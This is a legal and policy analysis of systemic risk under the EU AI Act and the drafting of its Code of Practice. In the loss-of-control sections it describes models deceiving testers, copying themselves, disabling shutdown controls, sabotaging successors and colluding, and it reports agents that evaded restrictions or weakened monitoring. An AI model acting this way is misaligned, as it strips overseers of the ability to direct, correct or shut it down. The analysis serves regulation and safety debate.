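Palumbo thinks systemic risk may mean much the same in the DSA and the AI Act in practice, because both laws address large-scale harm to overlapping interests. Hacker and colleagues place more weight on the differences and think the DSA identifies systemic risk better. A platform with 45 million users must meet the DSA's duties even if a rival has more advanced technology, whereas a model's place in the AI Act's upper tier depends partly on how it compares with its rivals.

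The lists of protected interests also differ less than they seem to. The DSA's list is open, so companies and regulators can identify risks beyond its four groups. The AI Act's list appears closed, but Palumbo argues that "society as a whole" is broad enough to make it open in practice. Instead, the phrase "specific to" narrows the AI Act's definition, as does "Union market" on the narrow reading. Neither phrase has an equivalent in the DSA.

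| | DSA | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, after designation | Providers of general-purpose models with high-impact capabilities, or with equivalent capabilities or impact according to the Commission |
| Source of risk | The design, functioning or use of the service | The high-impact capabilities of the model |
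| Protected interests | Protection from illegal content; fundamental rights; civic discourse, elections and public security; public health, minors, well-being and protection from gender-based violence | Public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole |
| Where the impact must occur | In the EU | On the Union market |
| How harm spreads | Mainly among the users of a service | From a model into the products and services built on it |
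| Open or closed list | Open | Closed in form, but probably open in practice |

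## Who drafted the Code of Practice and how its list of risks changed

Lawmakers largely left the question of which dangers the AI Act's definition covers to a code of practice. Under Article 56, the code should identify the type and nature of systemic risks in the EU, and under Recital 116 it should help establish a taxonomy (a classified list) of them. The drafters therefore had to decide whether discrimination belonged on the same list as bioweapons, and they included it in the first two drafts but removed it in the third.

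### How the drafting worked

The AI Office at first leaned towards drafting the code in private. Public and political pressure persuaded it to open the process, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, a CSIS article by Laura Caroli, who had worked on the AI Act in the European Parliament. The office invited participants in July 2024, collected 427 written submissions by September, and held a first plenary meeting with around 1,000 people on 30 September. More than two-thirds of them were individual experts and academics, 21% were from industry and 4% from model providers, which left about a tenth for everyone else, including civil-society groups.

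Participants could join four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three dealt with models with systemic risk: how to identify and assess the risks, which technical safeguards to use, and how companies should manage the risks internally. Independent chairs and vice-chairs, not the participants, wrote the text. The AI Office had selected them for their expertise and lack of financial interests, and it gave them legal advice.

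Matthias Samwald, a professor in Austria who works on testing AI models, chaired the group responsible for the list of risks. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament now at Stanford, chaired the group on internal management. In his talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos, the founder of the AI safety non-profit SaferAI, said their vice-chairs included Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had co-founded the UK's AI Safety Institute; Alexander Zacherl, who had joined it early on; and Markus Anderljung from GovAI, a research centre on the governance of advanced AI.

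These backgrounds are closer to catastrophic risk than to discrimination law, but they cannot alone explain why discrimination was removed from the main list, because the same team had put it there.

The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. Participants commented on each in meetings and through an online survey, sending 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second. They had two weeks to comment on the first draft. The survey form, the EU AI Office's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), allowed 2,000 characters for an answer about transparency or copyright but only 500, roughly 80 words, for an answer about the list of systemic risks. One of the 500-character questions asked how the list should treat AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. Participants could attach documents if they needed more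 space.

Model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs. In the CSIS article, Caroli predicted that the frankest exchanges would happen there, which could make the working groups less relevant. Civil-society participants had a workshop on 24 March 2025, after the third draft came out. The AI Office promised to keep survey responses confidential, so outsiders can follow the argument only through what participants chose to publish.

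### The three lists

Every draft had a main list of risks that all signatories would have to assess. In the table, "secondary" refers to a further list of risks for signatories to consider. The column for the first draft is based on summaries by the law firms Gilbert + Tobin and DLA Piper, and the limit to illegal discrimination comes from CDT Europe's *Code of Practice First Draft CDT submission* (2024). CDT Europe is a Brussels organisation that works on human rights in technology policy. The other two columns are based directly on the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* and *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

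| Risk | First draft (November 2024) | Second draft (December 2024) | Third draft (March 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Main | Main | Main |
| CBRN | Main | Main | Main |
| Manipulation | Main | Main | Main |
| Loss of control | Main | Main, as "loss of human oversight" | Main |
| Automated AI research | Main | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control |
| Discrimination | Main, if large-scale and illegal | Main, if large-scale and illegal | Secondary |
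| Election interference and harm to democracy | Main, under manipulation | Main, under manipulation | Secondary |
| Privacy | Not on the main list | Secondary | Secondary |
| Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | Not on the main list | Secondary | Secondary |

The third draft removed discrimination from the main list of risks, though some accounts mistakenly date the change to the second. Section 3.2 of the second draft lists five risks that signatories "commit to treating" as systemic, including "large-scale, illegal discrimination". Appendix 1.1 of the third draft lists only four main risks, and non-discrimination appears in Appendix 1.2, under "other types of risks for potential consideration". Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), two of whom took part in the process, also date the change to the third draft in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*.

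The category in the second draft was already fairly narrow. It covered, for example, a model that many companies use for high-stakes decisions and that leads to illegal discrimination against large numbers of people. It excluded deliberate misuse, so it would not have covered an employer telling a model to reject all Roma applicants.

Manipulation stayed on the main list, but the chairs redefined it. The second draft tied it to risks to fundamental rights or democratic values and gave large-scale election interference as the main example. The third draft described it as distorting people's behaviour, especially over repeated interactions, in a way that causes significant, large-scale harm. The new examples were large-scale fraud, the manipulation of high-stakes decision-makers, and the exploitation of people because of protected characteristics such as ethnicity or religion. The description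 no longer mentioned elections, though it might still cover a model that spread political falsehoods.

The third draft also dropped an item on "single points of failures" that had been in the second draft's secondary list. These could arise if a whole system relied on a small number of models, a risk close to the original meaning of systemic risk in finance.

### A different test for adding risks

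The chairs also changed the considerations for deciding which further risks are systemic. Three practical considerations in the second draft were whether major international documents recognised the risk, whether a model provider could assess it, and whether anyone had already shown how to assess parts of it. These considerations favour counting discrimination as systemic, because the G7's Hiroshima code names it and researchers had published many tests of bias in general-purpose models.

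The third draft removed all three. The chairs explained that such considerations could change over time and depend on a signatory's circumstances. They kept the more abstract features of a systemic risk:

- the harm can occur quickly
- it can cascade through society
- it is very difficult to reverse
- a few people or events can cause a great deal of it

They also required the risk to have a significant impact, and the first item on their list was that it should be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A cyberattack on a power grid fits this description much better than a biased hiring model, whose harm builds up over thousands of separate decisions.

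The AI Office had already questioned whether the code was the right place for these choices. In a note in the second draft, it said that systemic risk must mean the same thing for every provider, including those that don't sign the code, and suggested that parts of the list might ultimately belong in its own guidelines.

### Evidence or precaution

Rights-focused participants had objected to the list from the beginning. In its submission on the first draft, CDT Europe called the priorities "backwards", noting that cyber offence and CBRN came first and discrimination last. It saw no clear evidence that current or imminent models made weapons or hacking much more dangerous than existing technology already did, and it described loss of control as "fuzzily conceptualised". By contrast, researchers had already found bias against speakers of certain dialects, racial myths in medical answers, and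 race and gender bias in hiring.

CDT Europe's argument was partly about money and staff. A provider that spends much of its limited testing budget on speculative dangers has less left for harms that are already happening. This matters most for small companies and open-source projects. The assessment of the evidence applied to the models of 2024, but the budget problem doesn't depend on that assessment.

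The submission also contained specific requests:

- **Discrimination:** remove "large-scale", which could lead providers to neglect small minorities, and "illegal", because it is unclear how equality law applies to AI models.
- **Sexual abuse:** add child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.
- **Privacy:** add invasions of privacy and mass surveillance.
- **Order:** put the best-evidenced risks first, or state that the order is random.

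In the second draft, the chairs put sexual abuse material and privacy on the secondary list but kept both qualifiers on discrimination.

CDT Europe also warned that providers' efforts to reduce the listed risks, even those it had wanted added, could threaten free expression. Vaccine research can look much like biological weapons research, and every election campaign tries to persuade people. Filters against sexual abuse material could block sex education. CDT Europe wanted narrower definitions and, where possible, safeguards based on users' behaviour instead of the content of their requests.

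The drafts were more precautionary. The preamble to the systemic-risk rules in the second draft invoked the precautionary principle, especially for risks that scientists did not yet have enough data to assess fully. In the same preamble, signatories were also asked to consider where research and adoption were heading. The third draft required providers to forecast when their models would gain certain dangerous capabilities, and to have procedures for identifying changes in risk that would justify pausing development.

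People focused on catastrophic risk generally favour this approach. The two sides could therefore agree that evidence for loss of control was weaker than evidence for bias and still draw opposite conclusions. CDT Europe treated weak evidence as a reason to give a risk lower priority, but on the precautionary view it can be a reason to start testing early.

### Outside checks and openness

The groups agreed more on outside evaluation and transparency. Testing a model for bias and testing it for knowledge of pathogens both require someone other than the developer to examine it. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute on data and AI, compared general-purpose models to car engines. Regulators set safety standards for an engine instead of separately certifying every vehicle model that uses it. This argument for placing duties on model developers applies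 whichever danger one fears most.

The third draft weakened the transparency rules. The second draft had required signatories to publish their safety frameworks and model reports, with redactions, but the third required this only where publication was necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The chairs wrote that this was closer to the AI Act, although they acknowledged that publication was already common practice in the industry.

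Several participants objected to weaker transparency rules in the draft, including those for ordinary models. CAIDP, a policy organisation that belonged to three of the working groups, complained that providers would have to disclose only "contact details" to the public. WITNESS, which helps people use video to defend human rights, used its *EU AI Act* (2025) to criticise the changes to transparency, risk assessment and copyright. In the European Writers' Council's *Code of Practice*, writers and rights groups urged the Commission to restore public transparency.

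Some of the industry agreed with the rights groups that the draft asked for too little openness, even if they wanted different risks on the list. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) called the reduction in transparency a concern for smaller companies, which often build on other developers' models. The company, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, also objected to "two of the most problematic categories" on the main list.

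The chairs also made cuts to the code that providers would have welcomed. They removed fixed six-monthly re-evaluations, monitoring of retired models and the performance indicators for each measure. They attributed many changes to "stakeholder feedback" without identifying the stakeholders. Caroli had expected providers to complain about excessive burdens and threats to trade secrets, but the drafts do not show how much the providers' workshops contributed to these changes.

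### The chairs' reasons

The chairs explained the shorter list in notes to the third draft. They wrote that they had "sharpened" it to focus on risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, wording close to that of Article 3(65). They accepted that some of the removed risks were serious, but thought they were better handled by other rules, including the AI Act's chapters on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation and the DSA.

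They also wanted a flexible code that let providers add risks later, so that it would not lock in "an inappropriately small set" while so much was uncertain. This is a reason to have a secondary list, but it doesn't explain why discrimination had to move there, because the second draft already had such a list.

The chairs apparently gave further reasons in an online explainer. A joint letter from civil society quotes and disputes them. One was to make compliance "as easy as possible" by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. The signatories replied that only one of the company frameworks cited in the explainer seriously addressed human rights and child sexual abuse material. Another reason was that harm to rights arises more clearly in finished AI systems than in the underlying models.

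The argument about other laws has since weakened, because the Digital Omnibus postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses such as hiring.

Brando Benifei told Fortune (2025) that the political climate might have contributed to the weaker text. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues thought the process was "buckling under pressure from corporate interests". They reported that someone at the civil-society workshop had described a need to ask less of AI companies so that Europe would not miss out on innovation. The workshop's rules barred them from naming the speaker. These accounts make outside pressure plausible, but the chairs' legal reason is also a common reading of the Act, and the chairs may simply have come to accept it.

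### The letters of March and April 2025

CDT Europe published its objections, *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark*, on 18 March 2025. It pointed out that the AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes fundamental rights and that Recital 110 names bias, discrimination and harm to privacy.

A week later, people who had negotiated the Act joined the dispute. Seven members of the European Parliament and Carme Artigas, who had led the talks for Spain, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers see EU legislators raise ‘great concern’*, and Fortune date the letter to 25 March, but Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* places it at the end of the previous week.

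In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (Benifei and Artigas, 2025), the negotiators objected that assessing risks to rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary". They warned that providers with more extreme political positions could use this freedom to distort European elections and restrict access to information. They also argued that the Act did not allow the draft's ranking of systemic risks. They asked Virkkunen to reject, if necessary, any code that failed to protect society against risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy. Dutch MEP Kim van Sparrentak, who signed the letter, called the change "unbelievable" (DutchNews, *MEPs warn Brussels on watering down AI risk regulations*, 2025).

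The letter is good evidence of what several negotiators believed they had agreed, but weaker evidence of what the law means, because they wrote it more than a year after the deal and without the many governments that had also taken part. Caroli, who advised Benifei for ten years, wrote in an article with Lazaro Cabrera and Harris that Recital 110 was "intentionally and almost entirely" taken from the Hiroshima code. This supports the view that the negotiators copied the G7's list deliberately.

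Civil-society participants sent Virkkunen a joint letter in the same week, CDT's *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025). They wanted fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images on the main list. The 16 signatories included Avaaz, ARTICLE 19, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the children's rights organisation 5Rights and several individual experts. 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants in the EUs Code* (2025), posted in April, appears to be the same letter.

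They were particularly concerned about the list's effect on the rest of the code. Outside assessors would examine only the systemic risks that a provider had identified. If a provider decided that its model's bias was not systemic, an independent expert might test the model for cyberattacks and never look at how it ranks women's CVs. The provider could also argue that it didn't need to share information about bias with a company building recruitment software on the model. The dispute over the list therefore also affected outside evaluation and transparency, on which the groups already agreed.

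This may help explain why The Future Society and Pour Demain signed, as both do much of their work on the safety of the most advanced models. The signatories also asked for a longer list without asking the chairs to remove anything, and they didn't repeat CDT Europe's complaint that CBRN and loss of control had too high a priority. Participants who disagreed about which danger was worse could still agree that providers should assess both.

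### Whether the secondary risks were optional

The critics slightly overstated the change when they described the secondary risks as voluntary or optional. Under Measure II.3.1 of the third draft, signatories "shall additionally select" another systemic risk if they can reasonably foresee that the model will pose it and if it is specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. But the provider would be the first to judge whether these conditions were met, and the chairs themselves described the rule more loosely, writing that providers "may choose" to assess additional risks.

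A provider's new model might score men's CVs slightly higher than women's. Under the second draft, the provider would have had to include large-scale illegal discrimination when identifying the model's risks. Under the third, it could observe that older models have the same bias, conclude that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities, and assess it no further. It would have to document its selection of risks in its report on the model, so the AI Office could challenge the decision.

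The change was smaller for privacy and sexual abuse material, which had never been on the main list. In the second draft, signatories committed to considering these risks when looking for further ones. In the third, signatories would consider them "as appropriate". The joint letter's description of a downgrade to "voluntary measures" therefore fits discrimination better than the other risks it mentions.

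For each risk on the main list, signatories also had to define levels of danger in advance, including one they would not accept. The third draft illustrated this with a model that could fully automate cyberattacks on the scale of a well-resourced state, and with one that sabotaged future models by corrupting their training data. The chairs made these levels optional for other risks because some participants had pointed out that defining them might not be appropriate. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues quote the chairs' explanation as evidence that the secondary risks had become optional, but it concerns the levels, not whether signatories had to assess the risks.

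A company can describe a cyberattack that its model must never make possible, but it is much harder to set a threshold at which discrimination becomes unacceptable, because any threshold implies that some discrimination below it is acceptable. The chairs could have addressed this difficulty by keeping discrimination on the main list and exempting it only from the duty to set a threshold, without making the whole assessment conditional.

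### From the third draft to the final Code

Comments on the third draft closed on 30 March 2025. The AI Act had called for a finished code by 2 May, but it appeared only in July, with the same four risks on its mandatory list. By then, Benifei was willing to accept it. In Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*, he and Michael McNamara, his co-chair on Parliament's working group on AI, welcomed the text as a compromise and a "first level of protection", but worried about how companies and the Commission would apply it. Campos praised it as very comprehensive on risk management.

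## Loss of control and mass harm as systemic risks

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in its summary that a company that signs the Code's safety chapter must always assess the four risks on its mandatory list. This applies even if the company doubts that those risks meet the legal definition. But the Code is voluntary and cannot add to the law, so a company that hasn't signed can still argue that loss of control is not a systemic risk under Article 3(65).

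### The four specified systemic risks

Appendix 1.4 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* defines the four risks:

- **CBRN:** enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, for example by making it significantly easier for malicious people to develop, obtain or use a weapon, or by significantly increasing the damage it could do
- **Loss of control:** "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model"
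- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure, for example by automating the search for security flaws
- **Harmful manipulation:** enabling the strategic distortion of what large populations or high-stakes decision-makers do or believe, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting

The final text on manipulation also mentions threats to democratic processes and fundamental rights, which partly restores the link to democracy that the third draft had cut.

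Loss of control is a worry about what a model does itself, whereas the main worry with weapons and cyberattacks is that a model will help people do harm. The Code lists several things that could lead to loss of control. A model might be misaligned, meaning that it pursues something other than what people intended or value. It might deceive people, copy itself, improve itself, seek power or resist attempts to change its goals. It might reason about its own situation, for example by recognising that someone is testing it. It might also create or improve other AI models without human direction.

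Appendix 1.3 distinguishes a model's capabilities from its propensities (what it tends to do) and its affordances (such as the tools and computers it can use). To copy itself to a rented server, for example, a model would need the ability to move its own files, a tendency to do so, and access to the files and a network. A developer can therefore reduce the risk by restricting access, even if the developer is unsure what the model tends to do.

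The definition of loss of control sets no minimum scale, whereas the one for cyber offence covers only large-scale attacks. Read literally, it covers an email assistant that keeps sending invitations for an hour after its user tells it to stop. But under the Code, signatories should interpret the appendix, where it is in doubt, in light of the probability and severity of harm and the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), so this case would hardly count.

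It also matters who has lost control. If thieves steal a model, its developer can no longer shut down every copy, but the thieves can still shut down theirs, so the model remains under human control. The theft is still dangerous, and the Code lists vulnerability to theft as a possible source of systemic risk.

### Loss of control under Article 3(65)

The Act requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, but misalignment is a tendency, not a capability. A small, weak model can also pursue the wrong goal, though it is much less likely to plan for days, evade the people monitoring it or break into other computers. The danger therefore grows with capability. This meets the requirement if "specific to" refers to the level of risk, which Hacker and colleagues think is the reading that best fits the current law.

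Loss of control would be harder to classify as a systemic risk if the category covered only risks of a kind unique to the most advanced models. Every report of an older model deceiving its testers would be evidence that the danger is real, but also that it isn't unique to the most advanced models, so repeated observations could lead to its exclusion.

Hacker and colleagues also criticise the Act for overlooking risks that arise when many AI agents interact. Suppose 5,000 copies of a fairly ordinary model manage deliveries for different companies and begin to pass each other instructions that nobody approved. Even if any one copy might be easy to stop, stopping all of them could halt deliveries across a country. The Code mentions collusion between models as a possible source of systemic risk. Under the Act, however, the danger would count as a systemic risk only if it could be traced to high-impact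 capabilities, which the model may not have.

Whether the other elements are met depends on where the loss of control begins and whom it harms. The table applies two of these elements to four hypothetical cases.

| Case | Significant impact on the Union market? | Can it spread across the value chain? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent that 400 European companies use to run their servers disables the controls for shutting it down | Yes | Yes, through the products built on the model |
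| An unreleased model hides a serious flaw in its successor, which the developer sells in the EU | Yes | Yes, through the successor |
| An unreleased model copies itself to rented servers and disrupts European power grids | Yes | Doubtful |
| An unreleased model in California disrupts only American hospitals | Probably not | Doubtful |

In the power-grid case, nothing passes from the developer to its customers. A regulator could reply that every product built on the model might have the same tendency to escape, but this reply works only if the developer plans to release the model.

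The Code offers another answer by paraphrasing the element as a requirement that the impact can spread across the value chain. A blackout spreads from one business to the next, including businesses that build or use AI. But counting this as spread across the value chain stretches the idea of a value chain, because the blackout would reach those businesses whether or not they used the model.

Recital 110 helps the regulator more. According to the European Commission's published text, systemic risks can arise "along the entire lifecycle of the model", and its examples include models that copy themselves or train other models. Lawmakers evidently had such cases in mind, which could persuade a court to interpret the value-chain element broadly.

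### Biological models that may not be general-purpose

A pandemic would damage public health and trade throughout the EU, so it meets most of the definition of systemic risk. But the rules cover only general-purpose models, and some of the AI models most useful in biology are specialised.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) examines one of them, a model for work on proteins. The paper finds the Act ambiguous about biological models. Recital 98 treats models with at least a billion parameters as general if they were trained in a certain way on a large amount of data, which could include ESM3. But under the European Commission's guidelines, a general-purpose model normally generates language, or turns text into images or video. The guidelines give a model trained only to simulate physical systems as an example of one that doesn't qualify, however much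 computation its training used.

A chatbot that explains laboratory methods could therefore be subject to the duties on biological weapons, while a model that designs proteins might not be. The paper argues that tying the category to human language obstructs the law's purpose. Under the guidelines, however, a model that misses the usual criterion can still fall within the category if it "exceptionally" displays significant generality. The Act's criteria for designating models also mention biological sequences as a type of input or output, which suggests lawmakers did not mean to exclude biology altogether.

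### Development before release

Developers often use a model themselves before they sell it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal commentary revised in 2026, reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. Anthropic used versions of Claude Opus 4.6 while it was still training the model. Pistillo also cites a report by METR, an independent evaluator, which found that in early 2026 the best models inside companies were about two months ahead of the best public ones. If such a model helps to build its successor, a loss of control could begin before any customer has access to it.

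Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of their models. But under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model is on the market or in service. Read literally, this exclusion would limit "development" in Article 55 mostly to updates of models already on the market.

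The European Commission reads Article 55 more broadly. Under its guidelines, providers must assess and reduce systemic risks continuously throughout a model's life cycle, which starts with the main training run. The Code's signatories accept much the same duty and agree to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable.

This reading gives the word "development" a purpose, but it is harder to defend if the company never releases the model. If a model escaped during training and the company cancelled the launch, the company could argue that it never became a provider, because the Act defines the provider of a model as someone who places it on the market. Article 2(8) would support this argument, and the guidelines don't bind the company.

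### Models that stay inside the company

Some models may never be released outside the company that made them. The Act applies to AI systems when a provider puts them into service, which under Article 3(11) can include supplying them for the provider's "own use in the Union". Pistillo argues that internal systems can therefore fall within the Act. For general-purpose models, however, Article 2 refers only to placing them on the market.

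Pistillo finds the most persuasive answer to this in Recital 97. Under that recital, a model counts as being on the market when its provider builds it into the provider's own AI system and puts that system into service. Most internal uses would qualify, because a model that writes code or runs experiments needs access to files, tools and computers, and so becomes part of a system. Pistillo adds that, under the opposite reading, the Act would oddly cover internal systems built on narrow models but not those built on the most capable ones.

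Much of this argument depends on Recital 97, which also says that the duties don't apply when a company uses its model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. An agent that trains the company's next commercial model is arguably essential to a product. The company could reply that customers will buy the next model and never deal with the agent.

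Location is another difficulty. If only staff in California use the system, the company has not put it to its own use in the EU. The Act can still cover a foreign system if people use its output in the EU, for instance if European staff receive its research results. But this rule applies to AI systems, and it is less clear that the rule would trigger Article 55's duties for models.

A company might also rely on Article 2(6), which excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo thinks this exclusion is narrow. A model that also helps the legal department has more than one purpose, and Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products.

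To separate scientific research from product research, Pistillo turns to REACH, the EU's law on chemicals, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research uses less than one tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions, while product research can extend to full-scale production. By analogy, training a small model to have a hidden flaw so that researchers can study it would be scientific research. Using a model to make the company's training more efficient would be product research. Pistillo acknowledges that the comparison has limits. Some pure science is done on a huge scale, such as the work at CERN's particle collider, and a discovery made for its own sake may end up in the next product.

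Pistillo concludes that the Act can be read to cover most internal use, but that the question remains open. California's lawmakers were more explicit. Apollo Research, which tests advanced models for dangerous behaviour, points out that the state's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their most advanced models.

### Military use

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Unlike the research exclusions, it doesn't mention AI models. Recital 24 also refers to systems.

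The difference matters if a company sells one model to both the public and an army. The army's targeting system would be outside the Act, but the company would still have to assess the model it had placed on the civilian market. It is less clear whether the Act covers a model built only for an army. The developer could argue that excluding a system must also exclude the model inside it, and Article 2(3) protects member states' powers over national security. The Act therefore gives the EU little power over some of the uses in which a loss of control could kill the most people.

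### Harm larger than a city

The largest harm Recital 110 describes is a chain reaction affecting "up to an entire city", or a whole community or field of activity. Some researchers fear much worse, including an engineered pandemic that kills hundreds of millions, or human extinction after a permanent loss of control. The recital takes its phrase about control from the Bletchley Declaration but does not repeat the declaration's reference to "catastrophic" harm.

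The words "up to" in the recital don't exclude disasters larger than a city. They apply only to the chain reaction, and the recital's examples of CBRN weapons and loss of control have no upper limit. The list is also open, because systemic risks "include, but are not limited to" the dangers it begins with. More importantly, the binding definition covers negative effects on public health and "the society as a whole", so it would be absurd to include a danger that could destroy one city but exclude one that could destroy every city.

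Because the Act does not name extinction, none of its provisions requires providers to consider that possibility separately. The Code requires "appropriate" scenarios for each risk but does not specify how severe the worst one must be. It treats irreversible harm as a sign that a risk is systemic, but not as a requirement. There is also no official method for weighing very unlikely disasters. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) found that the Commission had presented no specific method for calculating risk in either its 2021 impact assessment or its more recent guidelines.

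Suppose, using invented numbers, that each year a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing an accident that kills 10,000 people and a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster that kills all 450 million people in the EU. The expected number of deaths per year is 10 from the accident and 450 from the disaster, so a provider that considered only harms up to the scale of a city would leave out almost 98% of the total.

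The result depends heavily on the one-in-a-million figure, which nobody knows how to measure. If the true chance were one in 100 million, the expected deaths from the disaster would fall to 4.5 a year, fewer than from the accident. A provider could defend either estimate, and the AI Office would struggle to prove it wrong. Multiplication also counts only people alive now, so it leaves out the loss of every later generation, which is part of what people fear about extinction.

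### Whether the risks are too speculative

Carey calls the systemic risks of general-purpose models "speculative, diffuse" and contrasts them with financial risks, which are well documented. On this view, the category mainly reflects uncertainty about what AI might do. A law built on it could give the appearance of safety without establishing which dangers exist or how large they are. Carey doubts that systemic risk is a useful legal category for these models, but does not want to leave them unregulated.

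Carey also warns that a law can lock in a scientific assumption that later turns out to be wrong. To protect fish stocks, the EU regulated the mesh size of fishing nets so that smaller fish could escape. Scientists later questioned this, because catching the largest fish removed those most likely to produce large offspring. Tests for loss of control could go wrong in a similar way. A developer might train a model until it always obeys a shutdown command in the laboratory, but only teach it to recognise the laboratory, so that it could still disobey elsewhere.

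The objection has some force, particularly because the Commission can fine companies that neglect these risks, and a company should be able to work out in advance what the law requires. But the comparison with finance is less persuasive than it looks. The evidence on financial crises is good partly because so many have happened, yet even with that evidence, Kaufman and Scott thought five years before the 2008 crisis that chains of bank failures were rare. A rule that applied only after a comparable record of AI disasters had built up would come too late to prevent the first ones.

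The words "reasonably foreseeable" in the definition also answer part of the objection. A harm doesn't have to be likely, but there must be good reason to expect that it could happen. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* describes the Act as combining precaution with proportionality. Providers must anticipate reasonably foreseeable misuse, and the paper proposes adjusting their safeguards to the severity and uncertainty of a risk. A provider might therefore have to test for a dangerous tendency even if the evidence for it is fairly weak, while an order to stop training would need a stronger case.

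Foreseeability also changes with the evidence. When negotiators wrote the definition in 2023, the case for treating loss of control as a risk relied largely on theory and small experiments. By late 2026, developers had reported AI agents that evaded restrictions or weakened the monitoring meant to catch them, and agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face's systems. It is now hard to argue that an advanced model acting against its developer's wishes is unforeseeable.

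These incidents are much weaker evidence that people could lose control permanently, and even weaker evidence that the result would be mass death. For a lasting loss of control, a model would have to keep running while its developer, cloud companies and governments all tried to stop it. Experts can only make informed judgments about whether future models could do this, and they disagree. A provider would now struggle to justify not testing for the behaviours the Code lists, but could still reasonably dispute how much weight to give the worst outcomes.

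## Whether harm to fundamental rights counts as systemic risk

The chairs who drafted the Code of Practice left discrimination and harm to privacy off the mandatory list in March 2025 mainly because of how they read Article 3(65). Their notes and later statements amount to this argument:

1. A systemic risk under the AI Act must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models.
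2. Discrimination and harm to privacy also come from weaker models.
3. Discrimination and harm to privacy are therefore not systemic risks, so providers need not always assess them.

When the chairs finished the Code, they repeated the claim about capabilities in a statement that accompanies the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, calling it the "core component" of the Act's definition. They had written the rules for only about 5 to 15 providers, and they asked the Commission to clarify that the extra duties cover only risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

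They also argued, with some reason, that other laws deal better with harm to rights. The developer of a recruitment tool knows which jobs it covers and can check its results on real applicants, but the company that trained the underlying model often cannot. If the law already makes the tool's developer responsible, a second duty on that company might add paperwork but little protection.

### What the definition requires

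The critics first pointed out that Article 3(65) names fundamental rights and that Recital 110 names harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy. Benifei, Artigas and other negotiators wrote that making it voluntary to address these risks "was never the intention" of the deal. CDT Europe added that the serious incidents providers must report include breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. Under Article 41, the Commission can write its own rules if it thinks a technical standard does not adequately address such rights, and CDT Europe found it "perplexing" that a code could fail to address them without the same consequence.

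These provisions show that harm to fundamental rights can be a systemic risk, but they don't establish that discrimination is one. A harm to an interest named in the definition must still meet the definition's other conditions. The definition names public health, for example, yet nobody thinks that a provider must treat poor advice about head colds as a systemic risk.

CDT Europe therefore argued more ambitiously that a model's place in the upper tier already established the link to high-impact capabilities. The provider should then assess the model's large-scale effects, whether they come from its newest abilities or from the number of people using it. Recital 110 gives this some support, since it states that systemic risks increase with both "model capabilities and model reach".

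Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues illustrated the point with R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to DeepSeek, R1 fell below the computing threshold, but the Commission could still have designated it because it had many users. Under the third draft, DeepSeek could have signed the code without having to address the model's biases. It would be odd to put a model in the upper tier because it is popular and then ignore the harm that results from its wide use.

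But if every large-scale danger from an upper-tier model counted, as CDT Europe's reading implies, the words "specific to" would be redundant. In Article 3(65), reach is one way for a risk to affect the market, and it doesn't replace the link to capabilities. The chairs were probably right that the Act requires such a link, so the argument depends on what makes a risk specific to those capabilities.

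### Cyberattacks also come from weaker models

Weaker models do discriminate. They can also help with cyberattacks and disinformation, as Hacker and colleagues point out, and some may give a little help with biological weapons. If a risk stopped counting as systemic whenever a weaker model also posed it, the Code's mandatory list would lose cyber offence and manipulation, and perhaps more. The chairs kept both, so they cannot have applied the test in this form to every risk.

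Their best reply is that only the added risk of advanced models counts. Hacker and colleagues think this reading of "specific to" fits the current law best. On this reading, cyber offence stays on the list as long as advanced models make serious attacks significantly more likely or more damaging.

The reply justifies keeping cyber offence on the list, but it also means that the chairs cannot exclude discrimination just because weaker models are biased too. They need evidence that advanced models add no significant discrimination or harm to privacy. Their note explaining the shorter list, published by the European Commission, contains no such evidence.

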